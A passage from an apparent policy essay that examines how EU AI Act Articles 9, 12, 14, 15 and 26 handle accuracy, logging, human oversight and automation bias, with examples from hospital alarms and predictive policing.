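Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and requires suppliers to state their accuracy measures in the instructions for use. It sets no minimum accuracy, unlike the US braking standard, which specifies speeds and test runs. A supplier could state an AUC, which doesn't show how many alarms a nurse will have to answer. For systems that keep learning in use, the article also requires measures against "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", which describes the feedback loops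 in policing and hospital data.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". Article 26 requires users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is short for rare events, since a five-bed room in the Korean hospital would have only about one fall in that time. The logs also can't show an event that neither the software nor the staff noticed.

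Article 14, on human oversight, requires suppliers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can disregard its output or stop it. Suppliers must also enable those people to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article calls automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard against this bias, which, as noted earlier, training did not prevent. The article doesn't mention the opposite problem, the cry-wolf effect.

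Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before a system goes on the market. A supplier can meet this requirement with accuracy figures alone. The Act doesn't require anyone to compare outcomes with and without the alarm, or to show that the forecast beats a simple rule. Medical-device law separately requires clinical evidence, but police forces have no equivalent duty to show that their response to a forecast prevents crime.
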